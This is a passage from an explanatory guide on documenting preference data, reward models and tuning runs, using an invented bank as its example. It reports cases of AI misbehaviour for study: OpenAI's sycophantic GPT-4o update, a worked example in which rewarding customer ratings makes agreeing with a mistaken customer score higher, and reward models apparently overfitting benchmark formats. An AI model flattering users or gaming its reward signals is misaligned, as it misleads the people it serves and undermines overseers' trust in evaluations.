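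When a dataset includes separate scores for each aspect of an answer, people can put those scores to new uses. *MAPES* (2026) sorted 43,080 UltraFeedback pairs by the aspect on which the chosen answer had its biggest lead. This gave 14,169 pairs for helpfulness, 11,393 for honesty, 6,352 for instruction-following and 5,749 for truthfulness. In the remaining 5,417, about one in eight, the chosen answer had won overall but didn't score higher on any of the four aspects. A developer with only the overall verdicts would have trained on those pairs without noticing the discrepancy.

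Developers often drop details such as the strength of each preference before training, as Anthropic did in 2022. This does no lasting damage if they edit a copy and keep the original scores.

### Why disagreement is worth keeping

Annotators often disagree, and a dataset with only one final label per pair hides their disagreement. Jha studied MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs.

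Jha then looked only at the 2,885 pairs on which experts and crowdworkers each agreed within their own group. The two groups still labelled 23.6% of these pairs differently and named opposite winners on 9.2%, even though these pairs were probably the easier cases. Across the whole dataset, the share of pairs with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule for breaking ties, so the bank should record that rule as well.

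Disagreements between the two groups may not always matter. When Jha used the labels to rank six language models, both groups produced exactly the same ranking because the disagreements cancelled out. Jha suspects that they matter more for a reward model, which learns from individual pairs, but has not tested this.

Disagreement can also be informative. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which disagreement reflected ambiguous wording or differences in values, and majority voting under-represented some social groups. Some of the bank's customers may want an apology first, and others may just want the fee back. A developer who keeps every label can train on the split. If three of four annotators prefer A, the target becomes 0.75 instead of 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) built such "soft labels" from four public datasets, including MultiPref.

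Paying several people to judge every pair would be expensive and may not be necessary. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chat model in production, three annotators judged each item. Reward models trained on one of the three labels, picked at random, still did well on test items where all three annotators agreed. Single labels were much less useful for testing, because trained reward models scored about the same as untrained ones against them.

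Jha had to leave out another public dataset, PRISM, because only one person had judged each conversation. The bank has the same problem if each of its 14,000 human comparisons covers a different pair of answers. It could have a second annotator judge 1,000 of those pairs, which would add about 7% to the work, and have three annotators judge each pair in its test set.

### Annotation suppliers

The bank's annotators work for a contractor, which may not employ them directly either. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, counted at least 30 companies supplying human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. These suppliers can also get workers through other firms. GlobalLogic employs about 1,400 people to rate answers for Google, and The Nation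 (2025) reported that staffing agencies supply some of them. Mercor supplies reviewers for OpenAI's work, and another firm, Crossing Hurdles, has recruited for one of the projects, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026).

Each layer makes it harder to know who made the judgments. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an Inc magazine investigation into Scale AI's work for Google in 2023 and 2024. A former manager told Inc that clients required workers to have certain degrees, but nobody checked. Some workers submitted gibberish or chatbot output, and some of those the company caught came back by disguising their location. Scale AI rejected the story as inaccurate and said it had removed spam before anything reached customers.

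If P-17 pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice without disclosing it, the bank records as human a comparison made by an unknown model under an unknown prompt. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors working on OpenAI projects, two of whom said that people had lost their jobs over this. One said it happened "all the time". Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit the practice.

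Nobody has a reliable way of detecting it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 100 with such experience, 44 had seen answers that a language model wrote. Most of the signs they relied on were stylistic, which doesn't help when an annotator only clicks on a choice. Speed, which 28 of the 44 mentioned, can still be checked if the time each comparison took is recorded. Timing won't catch everyone, though. Another contractor told Cox of sabotaging the work by choosing at random or picking the worst answer. Having several annotators judge the same pair offers a better chance of catching that.

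The contract is the bank's best opportunity to get usable records. Lambert writes that some suppliers have delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and that default terms often forbid the customer to publish the data. The problems above suggest asking for:

- a full record for every comparison, delivered with each weekly batch, so that the bank can reject a bad batch early
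- one pseudonym per person, which stays the same if that person leaves and comes back
- the name of every subcontractor, and which annotators came through each
- an account of how the supplier checked qualifications
- prompt notice when the supplier removes an annotator for misconduct, with the pseudonym, the reason and the comparisons in doubt
- permission to show the records to auditors and regulators

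The notice of misconduct is easy to overlook. Mercor says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. Removing them protects future batches, but the bank would also need to find the comparisons they had already made.

### Datasheets, data cards and individual records

A datasheet describes a whole dataset: why it exists, what it contains, how its makers collected and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. A data card is usually a shorter summary, often on the page where people download the data. A regulator or a new employee should start with these documents because they are far easier to read than 20,000 records.

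However, a datasheet can describe the method accurately and still miss errors in the data. A datasheet for UltraFeedback could have correctly said that GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10, even though about 2,000 of the scores were wrong. A datasheet can also contain false assumptions. MultiPref stated its assumption that annotators within the same group did not vary, and Jha could show that this was wrong because the dataset included each annotator's label. The bank needs both a datasheet and individual records, and it should calculate the datasheet's figures from those records so that the two stay consistent.

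Storage is the smallest cost. Even at a generous 10 kilobytes each, all 20,000 records take up only 200 megabytes. The bank can store each version of the guidelines and the judge's prompt once and refer to it by number in the records.

Labour costs more, mostly because of the written rationales. If each takes a minute, 14,000 take 233 hours and cost about £7,000 at £30 an hour. Asking for a rationale on one comparison in five would cut that to £1,400 and should still reveal a widespread fault, though it could miss a rare one. The judge's rationales cost very little, so the bank should keep them all, although a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its score.

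Privacy risks are the hardest to control. Annotators have to read the prompts, which may contain details of customers' lives. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found that contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations that included sensitive personal information. Annotators can also repeat such details in their rationales, so removing a name only from the complaint isn't enough.

Records about annotators can also do harm. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes public spreadsheets that listed workers' personal email addresses beside labels such as "cheating", and other files that named people the company had banned by mistake. The bank should keep any suspicion of misconduct in a separate file that few people can open, and record how each case ended. Data-protection law limits how long the bank can keep these records.

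If the bank can't afford every field, it can collect fewer rationales and second opinions, since it can commission more of both later. Software can log display order, timing, sampling settings and the judge's full replies automatically at almost no cost, but it has to do so at the time, because a year later nobody will remember details such as which answer was on the left.

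## Tracing data taken from other datasets and models

The bank could record its own comparisons as it made them, but it has less control over borrowed data. Suppose it wants to add a few thousand public comparisons so that its model also handles everyday questions well. The download page lists a source, but that source may be another dataset drawn from other sources.

Developers build public datasets by merging older ones, rewriting their questions, or having a stronger model write new answers (distillation). Mistakes and test questions in the original dataset can survive several rounds of this, even after the documentation stops naming that dataset. UltraFeedback contains exact copies of 811 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, the truthfulness test that caused Argilla problems with Notus. If the bank borrowed pairs from a dataset that had borrowed from UltraFeedback, it could easily and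 unknowingly test its model on questions from the training data.

### Rebuilding a history from documentation

*OpenDataArena* (2025) describes a tool that uses several language models to rebuild these histories as a lineage graph of datasets. The tool follows one recent dataset's ancestors as far back as it can before starting on the next dataset. In a larger run in 2026, it worked like this:

1. GPT-5.1 reads the dataset's description file and finds the pages that discuss its sources.
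2. Gemini 2.5 Flash visits those pages and summarises them in a fixed format.
3. GPT-5.1 extracts the links between datasets and classifies each one, for example as rewritten questions, new answers from a stronger model, or a direct copy.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro merges different names for the same dataset and looks up unclear ones online.
5. Human experts check any link whose confidence score is below a set threshold.

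The run started from 83 datasets, selected for their downloads, popularity and the performance of models trained on them. Most contain questions with answers rather than preference comparisons, although the graph also includes UltraFeedback.

Some chains were long, and the one behind the OmniThought dataset reached a depth of nine. Chains can also meet at the same ancestor. The coding dataset CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction descends from CodeAlpaca-20k by two separate routes, and a search for identical records confirmed that some material was included twice. In preference data, a duplicate record counts one annotator's judgment twice.

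Even datasets with no known ancestors overlapped. The researchers pooled 31 of them, totaling about 8.7 million examples, and kept 570,000 after removing duplicates, non-English text and examples of unsuitable length. It is unclear how much of the drop was due to duplicates alone.

The run also found leakage from five benchmarks, involving 19 datasets. One benchmark, Omni-MATH, has 4,406 questions. DeepScaleR contains 3,502 of them and Big-Math 2,554. Caco-1.3M, which draws on both datasets, contains 1,672, more than a third of the benchmark. Its makers could have inherited these questions from the two datasets without copying any benchmark themselves.

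The number of leaked test questions often falls as data passes from one dataset to the next. MathInstruct contains 535 of the 799 questions in another benchmark, TheoremQA. OpenThoughts2-1M, which used MathInstruct, has 71, and OmniThought-0528, two steps further on, has 35. These counts include only exact copies, so the true figures are probably higher. A link in the graph shows where test questions could have spread, but finding out how many did requires searching the data.

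The tool can trace only the sources that dataset makers write down, so it misses any they forget or conceal. If they write only that their data is "based on" another dataset, the tool infers the type of link from context or records a direct copy by default. The language models can also produce links that don't exist, so people check the doubtful ones.

### Rebuilding it from the data

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, traced individual examples instead. Their method, ATLAS, covers mathematics datasets for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's answer. They wanted to find where each question was first collected, such as a competition or a web forum, not just the dataset it was last taken from.

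1. They read 30 to 50 examples from each dataset and removed any added instructions, so that only the question and answer remained.
2. They computed a checksum for each question and went through the datasets in order of release, recording every dataset in which the same checksum appeared.
3. For questions without a match, software searched for others with a similar meaning, and people checked the proposed matches one by one.
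4. If more than 1% of the questions were still unmatched, the researchers looked for missing source datasets and repeated the process.

The researchers traced 1,450,827 examples this way and attributed all but 4,074 (0.3%) to 20 sources. Two sources, one of school word problems and one of olympiad questions, supplied 44% of the total. About 31% came from sources they labelled synthetic or partly synthetic. Someone who downloaded several of these datasets for variety would have got much less than expected.

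Huang and colleagues also compared the datasets with 14 benchmarks and found 36,148 leaked examples. Their detailed results include only questions that were at least 90% similar, but they saw substantial leakage at around 80% too. One match, about a game on a row of nine cells, scored 90.02%. The main differences are that one version adds a genie and replaces a general *n* with a specific number. An exact search or a slightly stricter threshold would have missed this match.

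ATLAS can find a source that nobody disclosed, which the documentation tool can't. But it takes far more manual work, and it can fail to match a heavily rewritten question to its source, while rewriting doesn't affect a documented link. Old papers and datasets also disappear from the web, and ATLAS could follow only a few branches back to about 2014. The bank should use both approaches on a dataset it wants to borrow, first reading the documentation back to the earliest named source and then checking the data against the named sources.

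Even together, the two would not fully trace preference data. ATLAS matches questions, so two datasets with the same prompts but different answers and judges would look alike.

### Skywork and RewardBench

In 2024 the company Skywork AI released a preference dataset of 81,973 pairs and two reward models trained on it. The larger one took first place on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, used only public data and published its composition:

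| Source | Pairs | Who or what wrote the answers | Who or what judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six models | People |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight models | People |
| Magpie Ultra | 27,785 | Llama 3.1 405B | ArmoRM, a reward model |
| Three other Magpie sets | 31,754 | Three smaller Llama models | ArmoRM |

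This is a better record than most public datasets have. It shows, for instance, that people judged only 17% of the pairs and another reward model judged 73%. The accompanying report also discloses an adjustment that nobody could have worked out from the data. ArmoRM often rated answers from a small Llama model above those from larger ones, which the team considered a bias, so they subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from those of one larger model before selecting the highest-scoring pairs. Only 42 of the small model's pairs are in the final dataset.

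Benchmark questions seemed unlikely to appear in the Magpie datasets, because a language model writes both the user's questions and the answers. Developers give the model only the opening of a chat, with no question in it, and the model generates the rest.

Nevertheless, some of Skywork's prompts overlapped with RewardBench's. Lambert, who led the work on RewardBench, published the evidence and the search script under the username natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. The script checked each of Skywork's sources and flagged any prompt that shared a run of 7 to 13 words with a RewardBench prompt. It matched 673 RewardBench prompts, 530 of them about mathematics or code, with 5,402 Skywork prompts, most of them from Magpie Ultra.

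Liu and colleagues then removed every Magpie Ultra pair with a matching prompt and released the remaining 77,000 or so pairs as version 0.2. By their count, 445 matching training prompts remained in the other sources, 92% fewer than before, and they considered these minor and probably harmless. But 460 RewardBench prompts still had a match somewhere in the training data, only 32% fewer than before. Some of these matches may mean little, since a shared seven-word sequence can be a stock phrase, but anyone who reports an overlap should give both the number of matching training prompts and the number of benchmark prompts they match.

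Nobody established the cause of the overlap. natolambert thought it likely that Meta had trained Llama on some of the prompts, in which case the model could have reproduced them when asked to invent questions. Outsiders can't check this without Llama's training data. Another possibility is that the matching prompts came from a shared source, since RewardBench took some prompts from a benchmark called LLMBar, which had taken some of its own from Alpaca, a popular training dataset. But LLMBar accounts for only 36 of the 673 matching prompts, so it can't explain most of the overlap.

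It is also unclear whether the overlap helped Skywork's models. When Liu and colleagues retrained them on version 0.2, average scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one, though the larger model lost 1.5 points on the hardest chat questions. The team suggested that many of the deleted pairs had favoured answers that RewardBench would mark as worse, but did not test this. The script compared only prompts, so a matching pair didn't necessarily show which answer RewardBench preferred.

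Huang and colleagues found something similar in mathematics. They removed leaked questions from two datasets and trained two sizes of model on each, and all four average scores rose, by between 0.2 and 1.7 points. An overlap is therefore a good reason to distrust a benchmark score, but it doesn't prove the score is too high.

The same script also found 15,349 matching prompts in Preference 700K, another widely used collection, and 2,394 in one called Nectar. Lambert could narrow down the problem in Skywork unusually easily because Skywork had published its data with a source label on every pair.

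Skywork didn't publish the data for the reward models it released in 2025, the largest of which used 40 million preference pairs, so Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, had to look for overfitting indirectly. In one part of the benchmark JudgeBench, every question ends with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. Wang removed the instruction and the repeated letters, a change that shouldn't affect which answer is right. Skywork's top model scored 13.6 percentage points lower, compared with drops of 4.6 to 5.9 points for four other Skywork models. That suggests the top model had learned the format of the test, but the subset has only 154 questions, and Wang doesn't treat the result as proof. If Skywork had published the data, Wang could have searched it for the repeated-letter instruction, which would have been a much more direct check.

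### Why the generating model belongs in the record

If Lambert's suspicion is right, the overlap came from text that a model had memorized, not from a dataset that Skywork copied, so a list of source datasets wouldn't reveal it. The record has to name the exact model that wrote the prompts and answers. "Llama" alone would be too vague, because four Llama models generated Skywork's Magpie sets and most of the matches were in the set from Llama 3.1 405B. A developer who knows which model wrote each pair can find the affected pairs without throwing out the rest.

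The generating model may matter more when it is related to the model in training. Wang notes that Skywork trained reward models from both Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Qwen3 8B on the same preference data. The Llama version scored an average of 6.4 points higher across seven benchmarks, and 13.4 points higher on one of them. Wang suggests that some contamination could come from an interaction between the base model and the data. Llama may instead be a better starting point for reward models, but nobody can investigate Wang's hypothesis without knowing both the generating model and the base model.

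The bank's own prompts are real complaints, so a model can't have reproduced them from its training data. But that could happen if the bank asked a model to invent extra complaints to cover rare situations. The bank should label such prompts as synthetic, name the model that wrote them, and check them against its test set as carefully as it would check borrowed data.

### Licences on data and on model outputs

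A dataset taken from another source can come with legal conditions. The licence on the download page covers only the rights that the dataset's maker could grant. If the maker merged several datasets, each may have its own licence, and one that forbids commercial use could be a serious problem for a bank.

Some AI companies' terms also restrict the use of their models' outputs to train other models, and some open-weight licences attach conditions to models trained on the licensed model's outputs. According to the published breakdown, 19 models generated answers for Skywork's dataset. A company that wanted to use the whole dataset would have to check the terms for each of them, and for GPT-4 and ArmoRM, which judged the answers.

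It is often unclear whether such terms bind somebody who only downloaded the finished dataset and never had an account with the model's developer. The bank's lawyers need to decide how much of that risk to accept. There is less doubt about the bank's own model judge if the bank rents it, because the bank has then agreed to the supplier's terms itself. The judge's 6,000 verdicts are outputs, just as written answers would be, so the bank should get written confirmation that it may train on them.

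A source label on each pair also lets the bank remove part of a dataset. If the lawyers object to GPT-4's verdicts, for example, the bank could drop the 8,504 pairs from OffsetBias and keep the other 90% of Skywork's data. Without labels, it would have to accept or reject the whole dataset. Any influence the pairs have on the model is much harder to remove after training.

### An intake checklist for a borrowed dataset

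The bank should go through these steps before any borrowed comparison enters a training file:

1. Save an exact copy with its checksum, version and download date. A name isn't enough: Skywork's dataset originally had no version number, and only became "v0.1" after the corrected release.
2. Follow the documented sources back to where somebody first collected or generated the data. Where the trail ends, write "unknown" and don't guess.
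3. Record the source dataset of every pair, the exact model that wrote each answer, and who or what judged them. Note any filters or adjustments to scores.
4. Save dated copies of the licence for each source dataset and the terms for each model, because both can change. Get a decision from the lawyers on any conflict.
5. Search for duplicates within the dataset and between it and the bank's own 20,000 comparisons. Start with exact matches, then look for rewritten prompts and have a person read the close ones.
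6. Compare the prompts with every public benchmark the bank relies on and with its private test complaints. Record the method, the similarity threshold, and the number of matches on both sides.
7. Read a sample of the pairs, including some with the highest scores, since that is where Argilla found UltraFeedback's faulty ratings.
8. Give every accepted pair an identifier that stays with it through later merging and rewriting.
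9. Have a named person accept or reject each source and write down the reason. If the bank can't establish who or what judged a set of pairs, it should leave them out unless it can afford to have its own annotators judge them again.

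## Recording the reward model and the training run

Training the reward model and tuning the language model both involve choices that nobody can recover from the finished weights, so each step needs its own record.

### What identifies a reward model

The record below is an invented example for the bank's reward model. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved partway through training.

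| Field | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | RM-3, with the checksum of its weights file |
| Base model | The downloaded 8-billion-parameter model, instruction-following version, with its checksum |
| Data | Snapshot of all 20,000 comparisons; no exclusions; equal weights |
| Loss | Bradley-Terry |
| Settings | Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶; 64 comparisons per step; two passes (625 steps) |
| Seed | 41 |
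| Checkpoint | Step 500, the most accurate of five on 500 separate pairs |
| Test results | 372 of 500 further pairs correct (74%): fees 237 of 300, fraud 100 of 140, bereavement 35 of 60 |
| Known biases | Picks the longer answer in 68% of test pairs; annotators picked it in 57% |
| Permitted uses | Tuning models built on the same base to answer complaints about fees and fraud. Not for bereavement, credit decisions or rating annotators |

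The loss measures how badly the model's scores fit the annotators' verdicts, and training tries to make it small:

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) ), where d = reward of the chosen answer − reward of the rejected answer

For the late-fee complaint, where d is 1.0, the loss is 0.31 (using natural logarithms). If the annotator had picked B, the same rewards would have given a loss of 1.31.

Some reward models use a different loss. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) also trained models to predict several scores for each answer, such as correctness and verbosity, and then combined the scores into one number. The record of such a model has to include the weight given to each score, because the weights can change which answer ranks higher. For example, annotator P-17 gave answer A 3 for accuracy and 5 for tone, and gave answer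 B 5 for accuracy and 2 for tone. With equal weights A wins by 8 to 7, but if accuracy counts double, B wins by 12 to 11.

A record of the base model needs more than the name of its family. Ahrabian and colleagues compared 40 base models and found that replacing the usual choice, a Llama 3 model, with the best one of similar size raised scores by 3% to 14%. The base model's stage of training matters too. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used the same comparisons to train reward models built on several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The best one built on the raw version scored 64.9 on their test, and the best one built on Meta's instruction-following version scored 72.8.

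Training settings can matter even more. With the same base model and comparisons, two passes at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ gave a score of 63.5, while three passes at 2 × 10⁻⁵ gave 49.8.

The bank should record test results by category because an average can hide a serious weakness. Malik and colleagues trained the same base model on two datasets. The Skywork data gave the higher average (66.7 compared with 63.5), but that model was much worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones (62.9 compared with 74.3). In the bank's record, the average is 74%, but the result on bereavement complaints is only 35 out of 60. Tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in eight, so the permitted uses exclude bereavement complaints.

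Reward models also slightly favour answers from their own base model. Malik and colleagues found this by having reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. The bank should therefore record which model wrote the answers in its test pairs.

### The two objectives and the records they require

The formulas for RLHF and DPO both measure how far the tuned model has moved from the reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y:

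s(x, y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the tuned model writes y in reply to x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model. If s is zero, the two models are equally likely to write y.

RLHF looks for the tuned model with the highest average value of

r(x, y) − β × s(x, y)

where r is the reward, x comes from a chosen set of prompts, and the tuned model writes y. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. Averaged over the tuned model's answers, s is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

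Suppose answer A has a reward of 1.2 and is 100 tokens long, and tuning has made each token about 22% more likely. Then s is about 20. A β of 0.05 gives a penalty of 1.0 and reduces the reward to 0.2, while a β of 0.0325 gives a penalty of 0.65 and reduces it to 0.55.

DPO removes the reward model by rearranging this objective. The best possible tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). It follows that r(x, y) equals β × s(x, y) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, that term cancels. Substituting β × s for the reward in the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

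loss = −log σ( β × [s(x, chosen) − s(x, rejected)] ), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

If s is 4 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one, and β is 0.1, the bracket comes to 10 and the loss is again 0.31.

Each symbol corresponds to something the bank has to record:

| Symbol | Record for RLHF | Record for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| r | The exact reward model, and any rescaling of its scores | None |
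| π_ref | The exact reference model | The exact reference model |
| β | Its value, and any change during the run | Its value |
| x | The set of prompts, and how often each kind appeared | The prompts in the snapshot |
| y | Temperature, length limit, answers per prompt, and the answers themselves | The stored pairs, and the model that wrote them |

The value of β is hard to interpret without the rest of the record. In RLHF, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so 0.05 may be a strong penalty with one reward model and a weak one with another. Setting β to zero in RLHF removes the penalty, so the model can drift as far as the rewards take it, whereas in DPO it makes the loss constant, so the model learns nothing.

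The DPO formula also gives an easy way to check the record. If training starts from the reference model, s is zero for every answer, so the first loss should be log 2, or about 0.693, whatever the data. A clearly different first loss suggests that the run used a different reference model from the one recorded.

### What the formulas leave out

The formulas treat the data as given, so they don't show which comparisons the bank filtered out or gave less weight. They also represent the reward as a single term, r. In practice, r may be a weighted sum of a reward model's score, a program's check and a judge's rating. A small bug in the program changes what the model learns without changing the formula.

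An earlier training run can also easily go unrecorded. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* strongly recommends first training the model to imitate the preferred answers, then starting preference tuning from the resulting checkpoint. Anyone who follows this advice has two runs to record.

The record should also include the rule for choosing which checkpoint to keep and the results of the checkpoints that were not chosen. When Malik and colleagues compared tuned models, they reported the best intermediate checkpoint across a variety of settings. Anyone who reran one of those setups and kept the last checkpoint might get a lower score.

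Manual interventions are the easiest choices to forget. An engineer might pause a run overnight, raise β because the answers have become strange, and resume in the morning. The final settings file would then show only the new value of β.

### How far a test score predicts the tuned model

If a reward model's test score reliably predicted the quality of the tuned model, the bank might not need some of these details. Malik and colleagues checked whether scores on RewardBench 2 do so. The benchmark has nearly 1,900 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most areas the reward model must pick the one right answer from four, so guessing would score 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unused questions from real users, which lowers the risk of the kind of overlap natolambert found with the first RewardBench.

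In one experiment, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven tests other than RewardBench 2, and 113 reward models each picked the answers they scored highest. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

Training gave a different result. Malik and colleagues tuned the same starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT is built on Llama 3.1 8B. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with β set to 0.05. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests of general ability.

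| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Tuned model's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu line, with matching training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three deliberately poor ones from the Tulu line | 42.0, 21.9, 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
| Two from the Tulu line, trained only on Skywork's prompts | 66.7, 65.6 | 57.0, 58.5 |
| Three built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9, 71.9, 69.4 | 54.5, 55.8, 56.4 |

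The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.9, barely improved the starting model when used for training, but it was the best of the 17 at picking among finished answers. A record should therefore list permitted uses for picking and for training separately. Among the nine well-matched reward models, the one that produced the best tuned model scored only 55.6. A low score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high score is little indication of how well it will work in training. Training results depended heavily on the base model and the training prompts, which a reader can find in the record but not in the score.

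All 17 runs used the same starting model and algorithm, and none tested tact. A more specialised test may predict results better. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), which also tuned models with 17 reward models, scores on the study's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the tuned models' results, compared with less than 10% for a general multilingual benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports a higher correlation for its own test of personal preferences than for other benchmarks. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), giving more weight to the mistakes that do the most harm in training usually improved the prediction, though it could still be weak. The bank's best option is probably a test made from its own complaints, and it should check that test against the models it later tunes.

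Judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict can fail in a way that their benchmark scores don't reveal. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used two such judges, which had scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2, to tune copies of the same model. One tuned model kept improving and the other collapsed, but rewards rose steadily in both runs, so a log of the rewards alone would have made both appear to be going well. On the benchmark, the judge used in the failed run gave reasons that didn't match a reference explanation for 36.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20.1% for the other judge. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges' reasons against them, and two judges are too few to establish what caused the collapse.

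### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

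In an invented example, a customer wrongly insists that a bank lost a payment. The bank's reward model scores an honest reply 1.0 and a reply that simply agrees 0.2. Customers like being agreed with, so a second signal, trained on their ratings, scores the honest reply 0.5 and the agreeable one 2.5. If the bank adds that signal at half weight, the honest reply totals 1.25 and the agreeable one 1.45. The agreeable reply now scores higher even though the original reward model hasn't changed, so a record listing only that model would omit the cause.

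Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy, and no evaluation used for release decisions measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

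The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which it could do because it still had that version. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good.

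OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't give the weights of the reward signals in the post-mortem, so outsiders can't check how much the ratings contributed. For its own runs, the bank should record every signal with its weight, test the signals together as well as separately, and write down testers' objections even when it overrules them. It should also name the earlier version it would restore.

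### Tracing a verbal habit to a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a later, more harmless habit in the company's models. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. After GPT-5.4, staff found that mentions of these creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere.

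To find out why its models mentioned goblins and gremlins, OpenAI compared answers from its training runs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. But the habit also appeared without that personality, and OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases over training. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy personality to other settings, probably partly because training data reused the model's own answers.

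In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins in Codex, its coding tool.

An investigation like this depends on saved answers and a separate score for each reward signal. The bank's 48,000 training answers, at 2 kilobytes each, would take up about 100 megabytes. If the tuned model started offering refunds too readily, the bank could search those answers for refund offers and see which signal had scored them highly.

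### What hosted tuning services record

The table compares the records of an in-house run with those described in OpenAI's *Jobs* and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning*. *Jobs* lists everything OpenAI's service returns about a tuning job.

| Record | In-house run | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Snapshot and checksum | File identifier | Storage address |
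| Base model | Exact file | Name | Name |
| Settings | Every value | Passes, beta, batch size, learning-rate multiplier; any may read "auto" | Passes, beta, adapter size, learning-rate multiplier |
| Seed | Yes | Yes | No field in the request |
| Code version and hardware | Yes | No field | No field in the request |
| Progress | Any measure, and every answer | Loss and token accuracy at checkpoints | Loss in training and validation |
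| Result | Weights | Name of a hosted model | Name and address of a hosted model |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the service trains in place of the whole model.

Some of these entries are less informative than they seem. A learning-rate multiplier of 1 doesn't identify the learning rate unless the customer knows the base rate. A storage address stays the same if somebody overwrites the file, so the customer should save a checksum of the file before uploading it. OpenAI's job record can hold 16 labels of up to 512 characters each, which is enough for the snapshot's checksum and both guideline versions.

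OpenAI also tests each tuned model in 13 safety categories, such as harassment and violence, and blocks the model if too many answers fail. None of the categories covers tact or accuracy about late fees. The customer can see the results and should keep a copy. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its separate evaluation platform, so customers who kept their only test results there had to export them before then or lose them.

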